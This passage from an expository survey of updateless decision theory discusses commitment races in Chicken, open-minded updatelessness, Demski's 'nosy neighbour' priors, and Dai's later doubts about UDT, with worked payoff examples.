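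Thinking doesn't reliably help, because a driver may deduce the other's commitment and then have to swerve. The driver who reasons less can in effect move first, regardless of the actual timing. Two updateless agents may each try to settle on a policy before learning the other's, and so decide while they know very little. Soto suggests that updateful agents might last longer because they avoid such crashes, but that they might also lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit their caution.

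### Revising the prior without updating

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that commits to a plan early and later thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan, while an *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of the new possibility then, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior among those still available.

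In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first after forecasting how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare whatever happens, so she commits to daring. The predictor then dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless. Let c be the prior probability she thinks she should have assigned to meeting one. With the same payoffs, a policy of always daring was worth −10 × c, and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares was worth −1. She therefore swerves if c is 0.5, but still dares and crashes if c is 0.05.

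Alice adds a hypothesis to her prior, but unlike an agent that updates, she doesn't condition the prior on what she has seen. An updating agent that has seen the predictor dare compares −10 with −1 and swerves whatever the value of c.

A normal predictor can exploit this. If c is one half and she foresees that Alice will revise her plan, she can dare just to make Alice think of crazy predictors. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both ex ante optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they choose optimality. When a reader objected that a revocable commitment gives up value, Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up none by the prior the agent now thinks it should have had.

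They leave mathematical uncertainty aside. If their rule is applied to the digit of pi, it seems the agent should keep paying, because it considered both parities from the start and calculating the digit adds no new hypothesis.

Demski wants agents to be open-minded about more than this. An updateless agent treats its prior as correct, but people are unsure which prior they endorse, and he thinks they should update as they find out. One commenter doubted that this requires any change to UDT. Suppose that one of two envelopes contains $100, the other costs $10,000 to open, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. An ordinary updateless agent can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and then opening the envelope with the $100.

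Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis is indifferent to what happens where it is false. Suppose an AI is equally unsure whether it should make rainbows, worth 100, or puppies, worth 90, and will later find out. He calls a hypothesis a *nosy neighbour* if it also values what the AI does in the case where the other hypothesis is true:

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
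|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | **100** |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be right | **95** | 95 |

Under a nosy-neighbour hypothesis, the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. The commenter didn't see how such a hypothesis could make sense. Demski was content with that, because his complaint is that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense that an updateless agent can't learn to ignore.

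### Dai's later doubts

An opposing criticism is that an updateless agent still disregards too little, because it ignores its observations but keeps its own goals. In one example, two agents have not yet looked at their goals or their positions. One of them, chosen at random, will be able to take $5 from the other, who would lose $50 as a result. Before looking, each would agree to a rule against taking the money, since taking it is worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $50 = −$22.50. A selfish agent that already knows it is the one with the opportunity has no such reason to hold back. But disregarding goals as well as observations makes decision theory look much more like ethics, and it leaves the agent without the goals it would need to compare outcomes.

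In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai raises a related worry about goals. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, with no place for "me" or "now", yet people seem to care specially about themselves. Dai lists seven problems, most of which he considers wide open, including the race to commit and the lack of a workable form of logical updatelessness. He also notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to anyone else's. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

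One of his problems is a possible counterexample to the claim that agents with other theories would want to adopt UDT. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population follows UDT, the rest follows CDT, and nobody can tell which agents are which. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 5 to a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. The updateless agents average 2.7 if they all cooperate and 2 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The causal agents defect and average 4.7, so a causal agent that understood the situation would not want to become updateless.
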